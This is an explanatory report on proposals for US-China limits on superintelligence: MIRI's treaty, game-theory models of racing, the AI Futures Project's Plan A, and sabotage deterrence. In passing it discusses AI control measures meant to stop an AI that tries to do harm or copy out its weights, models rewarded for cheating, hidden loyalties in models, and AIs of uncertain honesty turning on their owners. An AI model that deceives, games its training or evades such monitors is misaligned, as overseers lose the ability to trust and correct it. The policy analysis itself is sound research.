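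Members' purchases of AI chips from each other would normally be approved. Non-members' requests to buy chips or the machines that make them would normally be refused, but non-members could still rent computing power in monitored data centres unless the Council decided to stop that too. These controls are much more plausible than an embargo by middle powers against both superpowers, since the United States and China together have about nine tenths of the world's AI computing capacity. The two countries would still need the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to control exports of chips and equipment. Under the proposal, Taiwan could accept the rules without being a party, as it already does with nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the IAEA and the United States.

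A country that tried to build superintelligence anyway would first face trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If those failed, or if time was short, any member with credible evidence could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. The member would have to explain its action publicly, keep it proportionate and stop once the threat had gone. It could not seize territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but a country that never signed would not have made that promise, and some possible targets have nuclear weapons.

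The consensus rule makes enforcement unequal. The Council would review each use of force afterwards, but the United States or China could block any finding against itself. Each country would have to accept up to 20 surprise inspections a year and admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Council would have to approve each inspection first, so the United States or China could also block inspections on its own territory.

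This restores the great-power veto that Baruch wanted to abolish. The veto might do less harm than it seems, for the reason Acheson and other critics gave in 1946. If China refused an inspection, the United States would treat the refusal as evidence of a violation and could respond as it liked. But each power would depend on its own satellites, spies and informants to judge whether the other was complying, and a mistake could lead to an attack.

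### Hidden data centres and cheaper training

The authors think intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure whether agencies can find sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could break the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in 12 days, but the resulting model would be trained with less compute than some that developers had published by mid-2025. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP there would take more than three years, so hidden data centres of this size are a slow route to superintelligence if training methods stay the same.

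Better algorithms would change that. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, training would need 27 times less compute after three years, and the hidden site could match today's 10²⁶ run in about 43 days. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters. The 16-chip limit would need to fall to roughly half of one H100, bringing ordinary computers closer to inspection. The proposal expresses doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and opposes having governments try.

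The treaty would therefore rely on its research limits as much as on its chip rules. If those limits cut the annual improvement from threefold to 20 percent, a 27-fold gain would take about 18 years instead of three. It is hard to tell whether they could slow progress that much. A large secret programme would probably attract notice, but the authors concede that a promising new approach might need only a few people and common hardware. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

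Governments might also start with very different estimates of how many chips they were looking for. According to the proposal, smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The *Blueprint* for middle powers put China's entire capacity at the equivalent of 231,000 H100s in October 2025, less than a quarter of the proposal's upper estimate. If China hid 10,000 of these chips at one site, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months. The chips would use 7 megawatts, about as much as a large factory. Sales records, satellite images and interviews with technicians would narrow the uncertainty, but the United States could never be sure that it had counted every chip.

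The proposal makes one assumption that may already be out of date. It would let people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages of AI improving AI are arguably already visible, because coding agents now do so much of the engineering. If so, inspectors would need to know what models were being used for, as well as whether anyone was training a new one. MIRI's team expects monitoring use to be much harder than detecting training.

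### Would both powers prefer restraint?

Inspection can support a treaty only if both governments would rather keep it than break it. Katzke and Futerman think they would. They argue that if governments act rationally, put survival first and expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

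They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one holds back, it should get 0 and the racer 2, although their table appears to have these numbers reversed. A state would then choose restraint if it thought its rival at least 11 percent likely to do the same, so verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

They also give an example in which a rational government races. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Inspections that cut the chance of a secret Chinese project to below 10 percent would reverse the decision, so a treaty would not have to remove all doubt about China.

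Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn its other military secrets, a problem Katzke and Futerman take from work by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman. The problem is easiest to manage when the forbidden activity looks different from ordinary business and the economy does not depend on it. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. The MIRI treaty would also set rules far beyond such projects, for thousands of companies, universities and military sites, so their optimism supports a narrower treaty better than this one.

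### A model of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, analyse the choice in more detail. Their preprint has not gone through peer review. In the model, two states each choose once, either to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms both. A state that pauses can still win later, and does so safely. Four quantities determine which choice is better:

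- The capability gap, Δ, is the front-runner's lead. It starts at 0, when the states are level, and has no natural unit such as months.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe winner gets 1 and a safe loser gets 1 − W.
- The cost of catastrophe, C, measures the damage in units of a safe win. If C is 5, a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how far luck can outweigh a lead.

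If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a state that pauses has the same effect as adding 0.15 to the racer's capability.

The 15 percent figure is partly a judgement by Roussel and colleagues, and it covers catastrophes in general, including a permanent loss of human control. The median expert forecast of human extinction is often around 5 percent, but in a large survey, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more.

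Their model produces four "strategic worlds":

- In Preemption, both states race, because each fears a rival's victory more than catastrophe.
- In Trust, the two states face a trust dilemma.
- In Subversion, the front-runner pauses, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.
- In Safe Harmony, both states fear catastrophe enough to pause.

If two states are evenly matched, with Δ = 0, W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 5, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 5), or about 0.08. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

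| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| **State races** | 0.08 | −0.33 |

This is the Trust world, where a state does better to pause if its rival pauses and slightly better to race if its rival races. It should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 20 percent likely to do so. If C were only 2, it would need to be about 79 percent sure. Inspectors could therefore accept much weaker evidence if leaders greatly feared a catastrophe. Below a C of about 1.6, both states would race whatever the inspectors found, and above about 8.9, both would pause even without inspectors.

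The range is sensitive to the assumed risk. If racing carried a 5 percent risk and a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, Trust would run only from about 2.9 to 5.2. Sharing the benefits would help at either level of risk. At the original risk, if the winner's advantage were 0.7 instead of 1, evenly matched states could sustain a mutual pause once C passed 0.8.

A lead can make agreement harder. Suppose C is 3. Evenly matched states would be in the Trust world, where good inspections could keep both from racing. If one state had a lead of 0.2, they would be in the Subversion world, where the state behind would race even if it were certain that the state ahead had paused. This is a problem for the plan to build up a democratic lead before negotiating with China. The same lead would help if both sides were more afraid, because both would pause if C were above about 3.6.

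The pause in this model is less strict than the halt in the MIRI treaty, because one of the two states still reaches superintelligence when both pause. Each state therefore expects a payoff of 0.5. A treaty that might postpone superintelligence for decades could look much worse to a leader who wanted it soon. The model also leaves out domestic politics, secret programmes and third countries, and the authors expect additional competitors to make a moratorium harder.

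Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to expect more harm from losing control of AI. They cite open letters, American opinion polls, the 2023 safety summit in Britain and President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump has since revoked that order, and none of the evidence measures what Chinese leaders believe. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. This tie doesn't make their reasoning wrong, but their claim that a moratorium may be closer than people think needs better evidence.

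### The danger of convincing leaders

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race: losing it, causing a war, and losing control of the AI. They conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They therefore argue that the United States should improve safety both on its own and with others, and avoid provoking a race that everyone could lose. Dung also worked on the moratorium model, so the two papers are not entirely independent.

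They doubt that many leaders would attack a nuclear-armed rival over something that still sounds like science fiction. That could change if a rival's AI were clearly going through an "intelligence explosion", in which it rapidly improved itself. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments might disagree about who was ahead and both expect to win a war.

This makes any treaty difficult to time. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence have little reason to accept strict limits, while those who believe a rival is about to build it have a reason to attack. The early stages, which include hotlines and notice of large training runs, would be most useful before either government believes its rival is that close, because these measures do not require the two sides to agree on how dangerous superintelligence would be.

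### How the treaty might look from Beijing

A Chinese negotiator could object that a freeze would preserve the American lead in computing capacity. The treaty would restrict the chipmaking research China needs to catch up, and Washington could veto sales of the best manufacturing equipment. But China would gain a veto over large American training runs and fairly free access to foreign AI chips, which would undo much of the current export ban. American critics could object that the United States would lose its lead, which MIRI's team lists among the treaty's costs.

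Inspection would be just as hard to accept. American officials would question Chinese researchers and have auditors in some Chinese laboratories, while other countries would offer asylum to informants. The draft allows lighter inspections at military and intelligence sites and lets a government observe interviews with its own researchers. These concessions would protect Chinese secrets but give the United States less assurance that China was complying.

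China might also doubt that the United States would stay in the agreement. A member could leave after a year's notice, but would first have to disable its large chip clusters or hand them over. It is hard to imagine anyone forcing the United States to do this, and its withdrawal from the Iran deal gives China more reason for doubt. MIRI's team mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. These would make withdrawal less useful to a country that wanted to race ahead in AI, but in a crisis over Taiwan, the two countries could also use them to attack each other's economies.

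Finally, a council of two would contradict China's public position that the United Nations should be at the centre of AI governance. The United States and China could amend the treaty without the poorer countries that joined WAICO for a greater say. Giving some of these countries seats would partly address this, but under the consensus rule each new member would have a veto.

Beijing could reasonably ask for chips earlier than the full treaty would provide them, perhaps in the second stage, when it first disclosed its data centres. The United States would then give up some of its advantage before inspections were reliable, which it refused to do with the atomic bomb in 1946. A smaller exchange might be easier, in which a limited number of chips went to declared Chinese sites where both countries could test their inspection methods.

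## A negotiated slowdown to 2040: the AI Futures Project's Plan A

The MIRI treaty would stop the most capable AI from improving until researchers knew how to make it safe. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let AI keep improving under an agreed limit, so that superintelligence arrived in 2040 instead of 2030. The scenario runs year by year and has more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as verification and economics. In it, the American government makes good decisions throughout, while other governments pursue their own interests and cheat when they benefit from it.

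The project presents Plan A as a recommendation, unlike its previous scenario, *AI 2027*, which was a forecast that ended in disaster. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in late July, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the project's director Daniel Kokotajlo says the authors see a 5 to 20 percent chance of Plan A or something like it happening. Even if governments followed it, he sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. He recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

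The authors test a policy by working out in detail what would happen if a government adopted it. They call this method "scenario scrutiny", according to *Scaling Laws*, Lawfare's podcast on AI and law. *Additional research for Plan A*, the project's list of unfinished work, argues that abstract proposals can hide contradictions that appear once somebody writes out a concrete sequence of events. Richard Ngo, who had helped critique the drafts, pointed out that the method makes it hard for readers to tell which parts the authors recommend and which they included for realism.

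### From the 2028 election to 2040

In the scenario, AI in 2027 and 2028 is more capable and more profitable than today's, but people still have to manage it. It becomes the main issue of the 2028 presidential election, and the winner has five options:

- Plan D leaves the companies to race.
- Plan C slows them by a few months, so that the United States still finishes ahead of China.
- Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI to gain more time.
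- Plan S bans the creation of new AI systems.
- Plan A slows development for about a decade through a deal with China.

Amodei's proposal to use the American lead for safety work comes closest to Plan C, but it relies on chip controls instead of sabotage. In the project's short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, Washington negotiates with Beijing, but the talks fail because Washington refuses to let China check American compliance.

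Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text but is not one of its listed authors, describes the stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Together with Kokotajlo's interview, his account gives this sequence:

1. Around 2029, a series of alarming AI incidents convinces the president that the situation is out of control, and that regulating American companies alone would help China. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres. Each sends auditors into the other's sites, so neither has to rely on trust. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop.
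2. In the early 2030s, with the monitoring in place, companies train more capable models. A shared ceiling limits how capable these models can be, and the two governments raise it at the same time and by the same amount. Auditors check the training, and anyone can read the records.
3. In about 2035, AI matches the best human experts at almost every task, and the governments stop raising the ceiling. Companies can run more copies of these systems but cannot build smarter ones. The main check is now "control", which means preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries. Other companies' AIs watch everything it does and report anything suspicious to people, while security teams keep trying to defeat the safeguards. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades.
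4. Around 2040, researchers become confident that they can build AIs that reliably share human aims. Governments give these AIs the final say over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continue to make ordinary policy. Superintelligence requires a stricter standard of proof, which the AIs meet soon afterwards.

The last date is the most flexible. If researchers have not solved alignment by 2040, the pause continues, and Alexander would wait until 2100 if the AIs said they needed that long.

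On Kokotajlo's forecast, waiting for the 2028 election would probably mean starting the deal too late. His median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of that year, before the new president takes office. In the scenario, the deal begins a year before AI can automate coding, and *Additional research for Plan A* warns that secret projects would be much more dangerous if the deal began after coding was automated. The project would therefore also pitch the plan to the Trump administration, even though the administration has opposed slowing AI.

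In the final stage, governments would also be relying on work by AIs whose honesty was still in question. Kokotajlo proposes building trust gradually. While the AIs are no better than human experts, people can judge their work, catch bad behaviour and retrain them. Researchers would try to produce AIs that were honest in every situation they could test, then have vast numbers of them look for stronger guarantees.

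Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that this would work as written. He expects people and AIs working together to settle on wrong answers and proceed. He still thinks Plan A could be useful if it produced evidence alarming enough to make leaders switch to Plan S. Kokotajlo prefers Plan A partly because a new president might cancel a ban before anyone had solved the problem.

### Publishing the research

Under Plan A, data centres that train the most advanced models would publish their activity, including the design of each model and the methods used to align it. Data centres that serve customers would still keep their users' conversations private.

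Kokotajlo expects this to speed up safety research and expose companies that build hidden loyalties into their models. He cites a study that found Anthropic's model Claude was somewhat more likely to recommend a job if the employer was Anthropic. With full training records, outsiders could investigate whether the company had introduced that bias deliberately. He compares the records to the list of ingredients on food.

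The plan would also use publication to spread the most advanced capability among several companies in several countries. Slower developers could copy the leaders' methods and catch up while the ceiling held the leaders back. A company would also have less reason to race for a better algorithm, since its competitors would soon have it too.

Companies would lose their most valuable secrets, and Kokotajlo doesn't expect them to agree voluntarily. If governments would not force them to publish, he would accept independent auditors with access to the underlying records. That would be much better than the current secrecy, but the public would have to trust auditors whom a company or a president might try to corrupt. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports transparency because researchers could find out what is dangerous and stop doing it.

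### Making a breakout slow and visible

The plan depends on finding chips. The two governments could track new chips by licensing sales and putting inspectors in the few factories that make them. They would find existing chips by using customer records and looking for the largest data centres. The authors expect these methods to account for about 98.5 percent of chips. The monitoring equipment would initially cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre.

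Plan A estimates with 80 percent confidence that a competent Chinese effort to hide chips, starting a year before the deal, could secure between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence of it. If China hid 1.4 percent and could not add to it, while the declared stock quadrupled every year, the hidden share would fall to about 0.02 percent in three years.

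The hidden stock would still be large in absolute terms. A reader who checked the project's figures found a median estimate equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that inspectors would find some. Under the assumptions in MIRI's paper, that many chips working together could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 19 hours. The MIRI treaty aims to make such runs impossible anywhere, whereas Plan A accepts that a cheater might complete them and tries to keep everyone else far ahead.

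A hidden project would benefit from published methods but not from new chips. Plan A would therefore rely on additional compute for most progress and heavily restrict improvements in algorithms. Alexander says a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and the scenario puts its chance of success below 10 percent.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog replied that a secret project might be worthwhile for China even if it never won, because the deal would have slowed the United States. The reader underrates what China would give up, since its declared companies would face the same ceiling. But the side that is behind loses less from a shared limit, and a small secret project would add little to that loss.

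The scenario also has lie detectors that work on people by the mid-2030s. Officials could then prove they were not cheating, and refusing the test would look suspicious. The deal would have to work without lie detection in its first years, and *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, puts the chance of the technology becoming reliable in time at about 70 percent.

### Undoing the progress if the deal fails

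Tom Davidson, another critic, calls the extra compute "dry tinder". The deal would hold back dangerous research while the number of chips grew, so if the deal collapsed, the race that followed could move much faster than one that began today. If the United States started with 1 million chips and quadrupled them each year, it would have 64 million after three years.

Plan A's solution is to destroy the chips built since the deal. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or each could build its new data centres in a third country that its rival could easily reach. Kokotajlo suggests Mongolia for American data centres and Canada for Chinese ones, so that an attack on the machines would not be an attack on either power's own territory.

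In the example, returning to the original 1 million chips would mean destroying about 98 percent of the stock. Later in the scenario, those chips would be doing most of the country's work. Losing them would shut down factories and offices, and many people would no longer have the skills or equipment to take over. The economy's dependence on the new data centres is therefore probably irreversible, even though the data centres themselves may be reversible. Both governments would have a strong reason to keep the deal, but a false alarm or a faulty switch could cause an economic collapse.

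*Plan A by AI 2040* gives Davidson a different reply, which is that researchers are expected to know more about alignment by the time a deal broke down, and this could offset some of the danger of a faster race. That seems reasonable if the deal lasted through several years of successful research, but if it collapsed early, there would be extra chips and researchers would not have learned much more about alignment.

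### What other countries receive

The United States and China would negotiate the deal and later bring in every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies, without a global regulator, and all the governments could check the results.

Alexander describes the remaining countries as observers with a limited say. They would follow the rules in return for access to the AIs, some data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. He says including them would be a nice gesture but isn't strictly necessary, because they could do little with AI by themselves. Excluded governments would get more from this offer than from most of the other designs, though the two powers could withdraw benefits they consider a gesture.

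A country that hosted the reversible data centres would also become a target. The engineer Kyle Corbitt finds it hard to imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres on the understanding that the United States might one day destroy them. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the money could persuade them. Hosts would have some bargaining power, because the United States and China would need their consent.

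The plan gives these answers to the six questions.

| | Plan A |
|---|---|
| **Who is in the core?** | The United States and China |
| **What does it rest on?** | Inspected chips, published research and the threat to destroy compute |
| **What is phased?** | The capability of AI, then the authority people give it |
| **What triggers the next stage?** | Political alarm at first, and later success in alignment |
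| **What do outsiders get?** | Access to AI, data centres and money, with a limited say |
| **What happens on defection?** | Destruction of chips built since the deal |

### Growth of 85 percent a year

Even with its slowdown, the scenario would bring the fastest economic change in history. Output grows by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and by a little over 80 percent a year for the rest of the decade. An economy growing at 85 percent a year doubles in under 14 months, compared with about 23 years at the 3 percent that economists usually expect. Seven years of 80 percent growth would make the economy about 60 times larger.

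The growth comes more from the number of AIs and robots than from their intelligence. Once an AI can do everything an expert can, a new chip works like an additional worker. The number of human workers grows by a percent or two a year, while factories could double the number of chips and robots once or twice a year. AI does desk work at first, and physical work once there are enough robots.

Governments in the scenario come to fear even faster growth. Alexander points out that if the United States grew by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, the American economy would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. Member countries therefore confine AI-run industry to monitored special zones and allow the number of chips and robots to quadruple each year at most. Companies must buy permits, and the money pays for a "citizen's dividend", an income for everyone.

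In 2032 the American limit is 80 million robots, and a permit for one costs about $200,000. Selling all of those permits would raise $16 trillion, or around $47,000 per American, close to the $45,000 dividend that *Plan A by AI 2040* gives for that year. Alexander instead reports $25,000 in 2033, rising to $1.6 million in 2035 after adjusting for sharply falling prices. The dividend would grow 64-fold in two years, while output, growing at 85 percent a year, would rise only about 3.4-fold. Either the two figures rest on different valuations of goods, or the dividend is assumed to take a rapidly rising share of output.

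In Plan A, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, down from a little under half today. Well over 100 million people would leave paid work in roughly a decade. Kokotajlo thinks nearly everyone would be much richer, but he also calls the period "very bewildering and scary" and says the social changes could turn out badly. He worries that governments will care less about citizens whose work they no longer need. People would also depend on the government for the dividend that replaces their wages.

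Plan A could fairly be called a soft landing for relations between the United States and China, because both would approach superintelligence at the same speed and could see each other's progress. Most workers, and perhaps many political systems, would have a hard landing. This could also threaten peace, because a government facing mass unemployment might abandon the deal to win an election. The AI Futures Project lists domestic politics as an area where it is especially uncertain and wants help.

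The growth figures may also be much too high. *Plan A by AI 2040* forecasts growth of 30 to 60 percent a year under weaker restrictions, while many economists expect it to stay near 3 percent. The project says economists have done very little work that takes AGI seriously, largely because of this divide. Growth of 30 percent would give people more time to adjust but leave less money to compensate those who lost their jobs.

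### Whether either government would agree

Alexander thinks China might accept because it has similar fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. But according to thezvi, several critics expect Beijing to reject any deal that keeps China in second place, while Washington insists on staying first. Open research and a common ceiling would remove much of the American technical lead, which makes the plan more attractive to Beijing but harder for Washington to accept.

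The limits on chips and robots could revive the argument. The United States has more AI chips, while China leads in robots. If each country's robot quota depended on how many it already had, China would keep its lead, and the United States would object. A quota per person would reduce that lead. Each country might give up some of its advantage if the other did the same, but they would have to agree on how much each advantage is worth. Washington and Moscow failed to reach that kind of agreement in 1946.

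Kokotajlo does not expect the signing of a single treaty to settle such questions. He compares the plan to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials coordinated constantly even though the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project. But the two countries had a common enemy, and today's governments don't yet see uncontrolled AI as one. Kokotajlo also argues that advanced AI, unlike nuclear weapons, could easily turn on the country that owns it, so each side has its own reason to hold back.

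He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow them too. One early measure would require companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and 20 percent for research. This would give up some American leverage before the talks began, but it would answer the charge that Washington was asking for limits it had not accepted itself.

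Other criticisms concern politics and civil liberties in the United States. One reader of the project's announcement argued that a government that believed in superintelligence would take over the AI companies, especially since voters dislike them. A takeover would make a deal easier to enforce but leave far fewer independent developers. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, objects that the plan's controls violate the spirit of the American constitution's protections for speech and privacy, even though the plan is meant to prevent tyranny.

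Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the rules mainly concern specialised chips. An H100 costs about $40,000, so nobody has one in a phone or laptop, and hundreds of weaker chips are a poor substitute. This is a good answer for the early years, but it becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Alexander warns that dangerous training could eventually move to ordinary university computers, which is one of his reasons for wanting to finish within a few decades.

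The authors accept that agreement is unlikely. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to people who probably won't listen. Mowshowitz adds that crises can change politics quickly, as COVID-19 did when it led to lockdowns and cash payments. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the authors, thinks that even a partial version of the plan with inspections and strong transparency would help.

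### The risks of spreading capability

Plan A treats wide access to AI as protection against domination, but wide access could also help people who want to cause harm. Kokotajlo is not very worried about most misuse because he expects defenders to have more money and better AI. He is more worried about biological weapons, since one terrorist with an effective pathogen might defeat much better-funded defences. The plan would use some of the new wealth to strengthen those defences and would monitor the most dangerous industries in the special zones. Safety would then depend on continuous monitoring in every country with comparable AI.

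A commenter in the AI Futures Project's online discussion warned that if researchers keep publishing, somebody might discover a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on a modest computer. By then it would be too late to control the chips. The commenter would restrict publication, as the United States has done with research on military radar and nuclear weapons.

One of the authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, and that Plan A already limits algorithmic progress. The project would consider stricter rules if there were enough political support. Another participant said secrecy could also break the deal, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew the efficient method, each could use it without the other finding out.

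Publishing research while restricting it is hard, since a paper that explains why one model is safe may also help others build a stronger one. The authors are interested in a version of the plan that mainly limits the number of chips and restricts algorithms less. This version would be easier to enforce and would leave less computing power available for rapid AI development if the deal failed. One participant estimated that such limits could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. But fewer chips would also mean slower growth, a smaller dividend and less to offer other countries.

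Capability also might not stay spread out. *Plan A by AI 2040* expresses about 70 percent confidence that the plan would produce many AIs of similar strength. A company that could turn the same published research into better products might still pull ahead.

### The price of delay

If superintelligence could cure diseases, more people would die the longer it was delayed. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths and Plan A delayed it by ten years, the delay would lead to 300 million deaths, equal to nearly 4 percent of the people alive today. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 4 percentage points.

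Kokotajlo thinks AI is more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions, and he puts the chance of catastrophe under Plan A at 15 percent. Those estimates make a very strong case for delay, but the same calculation favours going ahead for someone who puts the danger from racing at 2 percent.

The authors also deny that their plan would give up most of the benefits. Thomas Larsen, one of them, told the critic Maxwell Tabarrok that they recommend advancing quickly to the level of the best human experts and pausing only then. Alexander expects these AIs to produce cures for cancer by 2035. If he is right, the loss would be much smaller than 300 million lives, because the pause would delay only the discoveries that expert-level AI could not make.

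Tabarrok objects that nobody would have learned from a pause in 2023 how to make a model like Mythos safe, and that developers have improved safety and capability together. He has a point about pausing too early, since researchers need capable systems to study. But competition leaves companies little time to study them. Kokotajlo believes companies currently train their models on flawed exercises that reward cheating, and that they could fix the exercises if they were less rushed.

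Alexander accepts that waiting is also dangerous. Arms control deals often break down, and the longer AI is delayed, the longer people face the threats of nuclear war and engineered pandemics without its help. He concludes that the delay should last decades at most, so he does not favour an indefinite ban.

### If progress stalls

The plan's critics often disagree with its forecast more than with its policies. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, finds the scenario extremely implausible because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Naam expects steep diminishing returns to prevent a rapid intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger seriously, agrees that adopting anything like Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

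Alexander responded that if AI brings only a few useful innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan doesn't matter much. A reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that slowing those innovations would still make the world worse for no reason, while people still faced the other dangers Alexander had listed.

The harm would depend on which parts of the plan governments had adopted. A ceiling on capability does little harm if no company can reach it, and the inspection equipment is cheap compared with a data centre. The publication rule could do much more harm, because companies that had to give away every discovery might stop funding difficult research, and the plan could then help cause the stall. Governments might also be reluctant to dismantle the system they had built for monitoring computers.

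Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes that the two camps agree in advance on what would change their minds. Possible triggers include a very severe pandemic and unemployment above 25 percent. Both camps could accept the agreement, since people who expect slow progress think the triggers will never occur, while those who expect superintelligence think they will.

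Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour it, since people have passed many earlier red lines for AI almost without noticing. Buterin's example triggers would also come late. A country with 25 percent unemployment caused by AI might already have systems that could automate AI research, and by then Plan A would be much harder to start. A better trigger would be the share of that research done by AI, which governments could ask companies to report now.

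## Stability through deterrence and reassurance

Plan A and the MIRI treaty both need the United States and China to agree on limits and admit each other's inspectors. Some strategists look for ways to keep the peace with little or no prior agreement while AI advances. One approach is to threaten any country that tries to build superintelligence. Another is to make countries so hard to overwhelm that a rival's progress frightens them less. A third would give a group of states shared control of AI chips and the ability to shut them off.

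### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tried to build superintelligence on its own could expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

MAIM is partly a forecast. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney summarises it as the claim that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, and will use force to prevent that. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to organise this response before it leads to a panicked attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default outcome, but describes the stability of such a standoff as uncertain.

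MAIM's supporters most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. The country responsible might also lose control of the result, so even its allies would have reason to object.

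A state that detected such a project would respond in steps, roughly as follows:

1. Its intelligence agencies follow the rival's progress, and its diplomats explain what would provoke a response.
2. It covertly sabotages the project, for example by corrupting a model during training.
3. It openly attacks the rival's computers or disrupts its supply of chips.
4. As a last resort, it fires conventional missiles at data centres and the power stations that supply them.

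The early steps are meant to show the rival that worse will follow, so that the last step never happens. For this to work, states must be able to see what their rivals are doing, have enough time to act, and be able to disable a project without starting a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are currently vulnerable enough for deterrence to work. Large data centres are hard to put underground because of their size and heat, security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. They advise governments not to protect AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as preparation for a breakout. Over time, states could add inspections, checks on the location of chips and perhaps jointly controlled off-switches. With these additions, the regime would look rather like Plan A, but states would begin with threats and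 reach an agreement later.

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM calls for sabotage before the rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is not very reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while the United States and China both have them.

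### Whether the threat would work

Critics say that MAIM has no clear threshold for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a clear enough case, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

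The power grid example is less helpful than it looks, because a grid failure is obvious, while a company could hand its research over to AI gradually, with no single event for outsiders to see. Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably suggest that governments could keep discussing what they find threatening. If talks failed, early sabotage would be a way to communicate this, although the victim might misinterpret it.

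The possible speed of a recursion makes the threshold harder to set. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if necessary. An earlier line would give rivals more time, but it would also cover more projects that would never have produced superintelligence.

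Even a clear line can't deter if nobody can tell when a rival has crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's designers acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of sabotaging suspicious projects makes a mistaken suspicion more harmful.

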